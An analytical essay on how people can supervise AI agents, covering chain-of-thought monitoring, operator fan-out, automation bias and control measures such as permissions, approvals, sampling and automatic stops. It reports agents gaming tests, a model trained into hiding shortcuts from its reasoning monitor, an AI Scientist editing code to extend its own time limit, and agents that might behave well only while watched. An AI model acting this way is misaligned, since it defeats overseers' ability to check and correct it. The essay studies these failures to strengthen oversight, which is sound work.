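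Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, gives the machine a larger role, holding that people and machines produce meaning together and that a model can contribute to a conversation without understanding it as a person would. Denis still treats the model's outputs as signs that people interpret, and leaves it to people to judge whether a claim is justified.

Both papers draw on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign has meaning partly through its interpretant, roughly the further thought, sign or action that it leads to. But a machine can also take that further action. A network planner's software could use the new spanning-tree algorithm to choose cable routes, and a second program could order the cable, without anyone involved knowing why the algorithm works. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), whose authors used OpenAI's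 models to develop some of the proofs, cited the algorithm within days of its appearance.

Lean makes this kind of use easier. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that each smaller result mathematicians add to Lean's shared library is available for later proofs. An AI prover can use these results as readily as a person can. In the Navier–Stokes run, agents could also work from a related result that other agents had proved only days earlier.

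Cabitza and Colombo cite Manheim, who asks whether memory, tools and contact with the world could make newer systems genuine interpretants. They consider this less important than whether people can trace a claim, contest it and take responsibility for it, so their argument is a good defence of human authority but a weaker defence of the claim that machines *need* a human interpreter. If human use is part of the definition of meaning, machines can't produce meaning without people, but they may still exchange results and act on them for years.

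Using results without understanding them is risky. OpenAI's sign error invalidated two other papers, and a false definition in a Lean library could affect many more. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to make mathematics checkable by computer, but warns that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. People who understand the definitions are a useful safeguard against such damage, and so is a second AI that builds its own definitions and compares the results.

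### Reading an agent's reasoning

People who are responsible for an AI agent need to know what it is doing, so in this case they are the ones who need an interpreter. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests may write code that returns the answers the tests expect instead of repairing the program. The finished code might look plausible, but the agent may have written its plan in its reasoning.

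In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a more capable model from the same company. They found that this could reveal shortcuts far more effectively than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs. A weaker machine can therefore do this kind of interpreting, as long as the stronger one writes down what it is doing.

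In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. According to the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

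Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number then rose by 26%, to 1,260. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Somebody who just counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. We can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in a leading model, but the result is a good reason not to train a model to make its reasoning look harmless.

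Written reasoning may also become less informative for other reasons. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step sequence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that monitoring is getting harder in general.

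Wiener worried that people would understand a machine too late to correct it, but people can also wrongly believe they already understand an agent when its chain of thought leaves out the shortcuts it took. A human and a machine reading the same text can both be misled this way. Either would do better to compare the reasoning with what the agent did, for example by checking which files it changed and running the program on tests the agent hasn't seen.

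## Whether a person can supervise many fast machines

Comparing an agent's reasoning with what it did takes time, and a person in charge of many agents has little time for each one. Robotics researchers studied this problem well before AI agents existed. They use the term **fan-out** for the number of robots one person can direct before the robots' performance drops below a set standard.

### How many machines one person can serve

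The usual estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before it needs attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to understand the machine's situation and put it right. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, credit the formula to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

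If each agent can run for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one operator can look after 11 agents. While one agent runs, the operator has time to help the other ten.

The operator in this example never gets a break. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the operator could help for about 23 minutes in every 33, enough for seven agents.

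About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. If one person spent three minutes checking each agent, a full round would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, and each agent would have to run safely for that long between checks. The whole run took 88 hours, in which a supervisor working without sleep could have checked 1,760 agents once, fewer than one in five.

With more supervisors, OpenAI could have looked at every agent but would not have learned much about what the agents were doing. Six supervisors on duty around the clock could have looked at each agent once, for three minutes. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 750 words in that time, and each agent produced about 13 million tokens, perhaps 10 million words.

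One person can direct fewer robots when the robots move faster. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, had people steer simulated robots through mazes in search of targets. They measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct at once, as the average number in motion. It was 1.5 with robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 with robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. But when Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, its fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because the robots ran into trouble sooner.

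The same would happen with AI agents. If the agents in the first example worked ten times as fast and still needed help after the same amount of work, they would need it every three minutes, and fan-out would drop from 11 to 2. Faster agents have to do more work before needing help to keep the supervisor's workload the same.

### Machines that wait for help

The simple formula ignores the time when a machine needs help and isn't getting any. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

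fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of three minutes would reduce the first example from 11 agents to six.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Some worked from tables of times and targets, while others had a program that armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop occurred with the program that fired unless vetoed, so waiting reduced fan-out even with a high degree of automation.

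Most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, happened because operators hadn't noticed a problem. They forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. One version of the software showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The main cause of delay is clear enough, though the exact percentages mean little because only three people tried each version.

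Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion using mathematics and simulation. When tasks vary in length, the simple formula gives the smallest team that a fully occupied person can manage, and good scheduling can raise that number. Scheduling helps when machines can detect that they need help, because a program can put their requests in a sensible order. It does not help with an agent that has gone wrong without detecting it, because that agent makes no request.

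Crandall and Cummings checked the formulas against what people could do. Twelve participants directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it blew up. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, and participants lost more robots with six than with four, so the best team size was between four and six. None of the four methods the researchers tested predicted this consistently. One reason was that neglect time depended on team size. People with only two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which made it look as if the robots needed constant attention.

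The figure of 500 hours for 10,000 agents is therefore only a rough estimate. The formulas also assume that machines need help independently of one another, but when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark, many Waymo cars needed help from remote workers at the same time. Still, no plausible correction would let one person supervise 10,000 agents.

### How many responses a supervisor needs

Ashby, who argued that no machine can change its own organisation, also described a limit on control that does not depend on speed. He called it the law of requisite variety, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) explains it with a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response available to the regulator, and each cell gives the outcome. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column. Then, if the regulator always responds in the same way, each disturbance leads to a different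 outcome.

With 1,000 kinds of disturbance and ten responses, each outcome then appears at most once in each column of the table, so at most ten times in all. The regulator can therefore steer at most ten disturbances to the same outcome. However well it chooses, the 1,000 disturbances will lead to at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes. To get a single outcome every time, it would need 1,000 responses. Ashby's example is a press photographer with 20 subjects that differ in distance and brightness. The camera needs at least 20 settings for all the negatives to come out alike.

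Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In bits, the example gives about 10.0 − 3.3 = 6.6 (allowing for rounding), which corresponds to 100 outcomes. Ashby also applied the law to dictators. In his view, Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", even though he seemed to have total control over the country.

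Someone who supervises thousands of agents with a few buttons can use one of them to stop the system. If stopping is safe whatever has gone wrong, that single response leads from all 1,000 disturbances to the same acceptable outcome. The limit assumes that outcomes don't repeat within a column, but the "stop" column then repeats one outcome 1,000 times. Ashby allowed for this, and showed that the limit falls as outcomes repeat more often within a column. Principia Cybernetica Web makes a similar point about a bacterium, which finds food and avoids many poisons just by increasing or decreasing its random movement.

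The stop button is a good reply to the law, but it has two weaknesses. First, stopping isn't always safe. An agent halted while moving payment records between two databases may leave some of them in neither. Second, although the button makes it much easier to respond to a fault, it doesn't help the supervisor notice one. The supervisor still has to tell faulty runs from sound ones, because no work would get done if every run were stopped.

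Ashby's law applies to whoever does the regulating, who need not be the person in charge. Ashby describes a controller that sets a target and a regulator that deals with disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without reacting to any disturbance. For example, a ship's owner can choose the port without responding to each gust of wind. A person could have authority over 10,000 agents in this way if the machines below regulated well, but people usually want a supervisor because they doubt that the machines will.

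### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person may supervise even one machine badly. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers left the operators with the tasks that couldn't be automated, typically watching the system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

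An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects and makes the output swing. Physical skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching the process may perform like a novice. That expert will probably have to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time for that.

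Watching the machines is no easier. Bainbridge cites a 1950 finding that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to correct.

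Bainbridge sees a deeper problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong in general, because checking can be much easier than doing, as Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 show, but it is fair when the only way to check a decision is to make it again. Bainbridge does allow that a person can judge more broadly whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

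Her advice depends on how a process fails. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure takes only a few seconds, engineers need a reliable automatic response, and if they can't build one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process at all. People who have to take over need regular practice, at the controls or on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automatic systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least experience from ordinary work, though companies that automated to save on staff are unlikely to welcome this.

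Bainbridge expected that people would always be substantially involved in automated systems, mainly because some tasks would be too expensive to automate and the public wouldn't accept risky systems without a human. Neither reason shows that machines need a person to organise them. Bainbridge's paper reviews other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Researchers have since tested how much people add when they check a machine's decisions.

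### When a person has the last word

People who check a machine may accept its mistakes, which is called automation bias, or distrust it and reject good advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes both errors. In one study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In another, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits.

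The largest review of such experiments now mainly covers older AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers, they selected 106 experiments with 370 results. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision.

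Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. If only accuracy had mattered, the experimenters would usually have done better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

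The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. Two tasks from the same experimental series show how this can happen.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
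| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. People who knew about birds seem to have recognised many of its mistakes, while people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews replaced more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that being good at a task also makes people good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but their review didn't test it. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

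AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so more tasks should now resemble the hotel reviews, where giving the person the final decision reduces accuracy. This is an inference, and the results varied widely between experiments. Most of the participants also chose from a fixed set of answers. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or a picture, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. The review also provides little evidence about a supervisor who lets most decisions through and steps in occasionally.

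### Overseers of a biased machine

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so a researcher can count the mistakes. Unfairness in hiring software is harder for overseers to recognise. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated as from an AI programmed to be fair.

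In an early account, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the advice, so trusting the machine too much can't fully explain their mistake. It later added that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still had an effect (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Overseers protect applicants only if they reject unfair advice more often than fair advice, and these overseers didn't. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on oversight alone to prevent discrimination, one of the risks that human oversight is meant to reduce under Article 14 of the AI Act.

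It is also hard to prove that a particular overseer has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that we can say a machine biased a person's decision only if we know what the unbiased decision would have been. A software company and an employer may disagree about what makes a shortlist fair, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the employer's overseer has to adopt the software company's view.

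More information may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, from November 2026, reports that explanations made people's decisions fairer in a simulated parole experiment. Participants decided without help, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and an explanation of its fairness. Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from explanations, but they measured performance in general, and an explanation that addresses bias directly may be more useful to someone looking for it. The experimenters generated the bias scores by computer, whereas a real parole board would first need somebody to measure the bias.

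### Checking an agent's work

An agent gives its overseer much more to check than a single recommendation does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, writes code and shows each step with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

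In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could take over whenever they liked. One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

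The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when one step contains a mistake.

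For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the more successful list, with links to the evidence for each item. Participants judged some answers with this interface and some with the original. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but with 48 judgements for each interface, that is a difference of two correct judgements, too few to mean much.

The published averages show that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new one improved their accuracy only by stopping them from rejecting two right answers. They found errors faster with it, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since a tick appeared whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

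These studies are small, and the participants in the last one had about five minutes for each answer. They could also search the web themselves, which many users wouldn't do for a minor task. Even so, people who knew about agents and were looking for mistakes missed almost half of them.

### How people supervise coding agents at work

Usage data cover far more people but are weaker evidence of whether they catch mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the user has to approve each action, so the human is in the loop. Users can instead turn on automatic approval and watch the agent work.

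New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

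That seems a fair reading of the figures, but they don't show that automatic approval works better. Someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting, so interruptions would tend to rise as people switch to automatic approval, even if they objected to the agent's work no more often. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. It couldn't count the mistakes for which users should have interrupted the agent but didn't.

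People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among requests from other companies' software, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is the fan-out problem again. The agent did part of the supervisor's job by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

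Most of this work was fairly safe to stop or undo. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, although that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Claude classified the actions itself, and Anthropic, which sells the agent, couldn't inspect the underlying records by hand.

### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents undermine the abilities their overseers need, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their August 2026 position paper reports no new experiment. It summarises existing evidence and draws inferences from it.

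Studies have found that people who use automation or AI for long periods can lose skills, think less critically and become less alert to anything unusual. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. Programmers also complain of approval fatigue, in which they keep clicking "allow" without paying much attention.

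Most of this evidence is about using AI, and an essay writer who hands the writing to AI isn't supervising the way a control-room operator does. Mitchell and colleagues infer that overseeing an agent has the same effect. This is reasonable, since people who use agents usually oversee them too, and it fits what Bainbridge saw in industry. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so any such effect would have plenty of time to develop. A direct test would follow overseers for a year or so and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research of this kind.

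They also describe a possible feedback loop, which is more speculative:

1. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan because it reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version.
3. The next version produces more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, because people approve those.
4. Overseers find these even easier to approve, and check them less.

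There is evidence for parts of this loop. Developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer models that agree with them. Google's accidental penalty showed that training can teach a model to leave out what a monitor is looking for. But nobody has observed the whole loop in a working product, and a developer could break it by checking approvals against whether the work turned out to be right.

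Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. Anthropic's figures give the objection some support, because experienced users had clearly changed how they supervise. A second objection is that better displays will solve the problem. The experiment with the new Magentic-UI interface supports Mitchell and colleagues, because people caught no more errors with it and were more confident when they were wrong.

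A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated yet, and that mistakes are unavoidable in systems that serve people with different needs. These are good reasons to keep some oversight, but weaker reasons to have a person check every action, because the value of checking depends on how often the machine is wrong.

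### When people do add accuracy

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 5% of its right ones. This reviewer does slightly better than the participants did with the original Magentic-UI interface. The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions as the AI improves and the reviewer's two rates stay the same.

| AI's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
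| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 |

The reviewer is very useful when the AI makes many mistakes, but does harm once the AI is more than about 92% accurate. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer helps only if they overturn fewer than about six in every 1,000 of its correct decisions. These figures are invented, but in general, a human reviewer has to become more selective about when to disagree as the machine gets better.

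People can manage that when they know something the machine doesn't. The Magentic-UI agent assumed that the family visiting the aquarium lived outside Washington state, where residents can get a different price. The family can correct that assumption even if it is no better than the agent at arithmetic or web searches. People can also help if they are better than the AI at the task itself, as with the birds, or if they can check the result quickly and reliably.

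The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If the reviewer can only pause a payment for a second check, 50 needless pauses may be acceptable in exchange for stopping six fraudulent payments. The same rate would be intolerable if the reviewer were cancelling operations that patients needed. A reviewer who can only delay actions can therefore be worth having even when the AI is better at the task, as long as delays do little harm and the errors they prevent would do much more.

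An overseer's alertness depends partly on the employer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before they see the AI's, take breaks and regularly do the work without help. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. If the employer mixes these with work it knows to be correct, it can measure both how often the overseer catches errors and how often they reject good work. Those two rates, together with the AI's own error rate, would show whether the review was removing more errors than it added.

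## What oversight of autonomous AI can rest on instead

Suppose a company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and 40 AI agents maintain it. The agents fix bugs, test the fixes and release new versions. Together they take 20,000 actions a day, many as small as opening a file. At ten seconds each, approving a day's actions would take more than 55 hours, so the company would need seven full-time reviewers. Ten seconds is also too short to understand most changes to a program.

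The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this as the normal case. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 10 holds that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of them. It says people should instead decide at points fixed in advance, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They can approve an action beforehand, monitor it, review a batch of actions later, or have AI help them oversee. The principle also proposes graduated autonomy, in which agents that prove reliable face looser approval requirements. The report mostly collects what companies already do, and it acknowledges that the evidence behind its principles varies considerably.

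### Limits set in advance

The dental software company can decide beforehand what its agents may do. For example, it could let them change code but not open patients' records, let them spend up to $500 a day on rented computers, and make their passwords expire every night. A separate program holds the passwords and refuses any request outside these limits, so nobody has to watch for such requests.

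An instruction in ordinary language is too vague to serve as a limit. In an example from Zhu and Cai, "Handle my travel" doesn't specify how much the agent may spend or whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket. They want software to turn such requests into permissions that state the resource, the operation, the maximum value and the expiry date. An agent that hands work to another agent should pass on no more permission than its user intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that people must be able to withdraw a permission while the work is under way.

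The agents must not be able to change the limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes the company Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Even a well-protected limit depends on somebody having foreseen the danger. The agents can't open patients' records, but they write code for the appointment software, which can. A bug in that code could make the software email one clinic's appointments to another without any agent exceeding its permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its wide permissions on behalf of one with narrower permissions. To prevent this, the company has to limit the appointment software's permissions as well as the agents'.

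### Approval for what nobody can undo

The company can reserve people's attention for the few actions that would be hard to reverse. It then has to sort the actions before the agents start. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging them by their consequences, because restoring a file on the company's own computer doesn't retract a release that customers have installed. The company might sort them like this:

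| Action | Can the company undo it? | Rule for the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a working copy of the code | Yes | Go ahead and keep a log |
| Delete a table from the test database | Yes, if it has a copy | Save a copy, then go ahead |
| Release a new version to the clinics | Partly: clinics can go back to the old version, but patients may already have had wrong reminders | Show a person the changes and test results, and wait |
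| Email every patient | No | Wait until a person has read the text |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) divides the work similarly, with logs and later checks for low-risk steps and a preview or approval for high-impact ones. Better engineering can also reduce the number of approvals. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design in which a program saves the state of a file or database before an agent changes or deletes it, so the system can restore it later. This makes many deletions safe enough to leave to the agents, but the system can't recall an email that an agent has sent.

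An agent has to ask for approval before it acts. Zhu and Cai write that if the agent has already done something irreversible when it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control". An agent that emails every patient at 2 a.m. and asks at 9 a.m. whether the text was all right has only told its supervisor what it did. A request can also come too late when the action hasn't happened yet. If the agent has already shut down the old version of the software, a person who refuses the new one leaves the clinics with no software.

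Waiting for approval is expensive if all 40 agents have to stop, and the company may respond by asking for fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. While a release waits, the agents could go on repairing unrelated bugs. They would postpone any work that builds on the release and check that work against current conditions before resuming it.

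People who approve an agent's actions still need to understand what they are approving. According to *Authorization Architectures*, the question "allow this action?" turns the person into a confused deputy, because they can't see what authority they are lending to the agent. People approve mechanically when they get too many requests, but with too few, a request may come only after an irreversible step, and nobody yet knows how to set the number well. Sorting actions can also go wrong, because several steps that look harmless may together do something irreversible. A program should therefore sort actions by the operation they perform, not by the agent's description of them.

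### Reviewing a sample

The agents finish about 2,000 changes a week. A programmer could choose 100 at random and study those properly instead of glancing at all of them. This takes much less time, and the company can use the results to estimate how often its agents make mistakes.

Suppose 2% of the changes are faulty. If the programmer recognises every fault, the chance of finding none in a week's sample is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. People who checked the Magentic-UI agent missed roughly half of its wrong answers. A programmer who missed half the faults would find none in about 37% of weeks, but the chance of finding none over four weeks is below 2%. Sampling is therefore a fairly good way to measure the agents' reliability within a month or so, but a poor way to catch a particular mistake. If a single change that week would be disastrous, it has only a one in 20 chance of being sampled, and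 it may already be in use when the programmer checks it.

Sampling could build the record that graduated autonomy requires, but slowly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 1,000 is faulty, the programmer would have to review about 3,000 changes without finding a fault. At 100 changes a week, this would take 30 weeks, even if the programmer never missed a fault. New models come out more often than that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and less than 12 weeks later Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm whose main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that upgrades its agents either starts the record again or relies on a record of the old model's work.

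A good record on small repairs is weak evidence that the agents can safely redesign the database. The Singapore Consensus says its ten principles cover agents that malfunction or that people misuse, but not agents that work as designed and pursue the wrong aims. Such an agent might behave perfectly until it had earned more freedom, especially if it could tell when somebody was testing it. Graduated autonomy is still better than giving every new agent full freedom at once, provided the company keeps separate records for different kinds of work and tightens the rules again when the agents do badly.

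### Automatic stops

Some faults spread too fast for anyone to review. The company can send each release to 1% of the clinics first, while a program counts the software's crashes. If crashes double within an hour, the program switches those clinics back to the old version and blocks further releases. A second program suspends any agent that deletes more than 50 files in a minute.

An agent can also be stopped in stages. The Consensus's companion report describes an IBM scheme in which the controls first slow an agent down, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases. Singapore's regulator recommends running the off switch on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

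People have to choose the measurements and thresholds in advance, and afterwards find out what went wrong and decide when to restart. A badly chosen measurement misses the harm. A version that books every appointment an hour late never crashes, so the first program would let it through to all the clinics. Measuring more things catches more faults but produces more false alarms. If the company tracks 200 measurements and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18% of days, assuming they occur independently. After a few months, the staff may well raise the thresholds until the false alarms stop, which would also stop some of the real ones.

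*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act in new situations or take irreversible actions. Automatic stops therefore can't replace approval for irreversible actions such as emailing every patient. They work best where harm builds up gradually and stops when the agent stops. They also go further than a consent screen at the start of a job. *Authorization Architectures* points out that such a screen doesn't meet the requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act that people be able to interrupt the system.

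### What a biology laboratory had to check

A programmer who reviews a sample or restarts the agents has to work out what they did. Passi and Singh studied how people do this in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, lets the agent run and then examines its results and records. Passi and Singh use the laboratory to illustrate three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent in real time, and steering it before it starts.

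The case for auditing comes from a laboratory that filmed a group of fruit flies while a small light went on and off, then asked an agent to compare how fast they moved in each condition. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one that the scientists at first counted it as a success. But the agent had measured only one fly, which happened to move at about the average speed of the group. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If three flies walk at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, the second one alone gives the right average of 10, but the same shortcut could be badly wrong with a different group.

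The team found the shortcut only because it looked at how the agent had worked, and checking this can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite another system, in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to find out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

For monitoring, Ryo used a cue that takes a few seconds to check. When a fly walks, its left and right front legs alternate, so a plot of the two leg tips should show one line rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present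 the plot check as an example of real-time monitoring, although the team doesn't watch the agents as they run. The case shows what kind of cue would help a live supervisor, but not whether the supervisor would notice it in time.

People steer an agent before it starts, by setting its permissions and telling it how to do the work. The team disagreed about how much to tell it. A short prompt let the agent choose the method and made its wrong assumptions easier to see. A long one supplied the intermediate steps, but the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run. A business has no reason to avoid giving the agent a solution, but it has to pay someone to write the long prompt.

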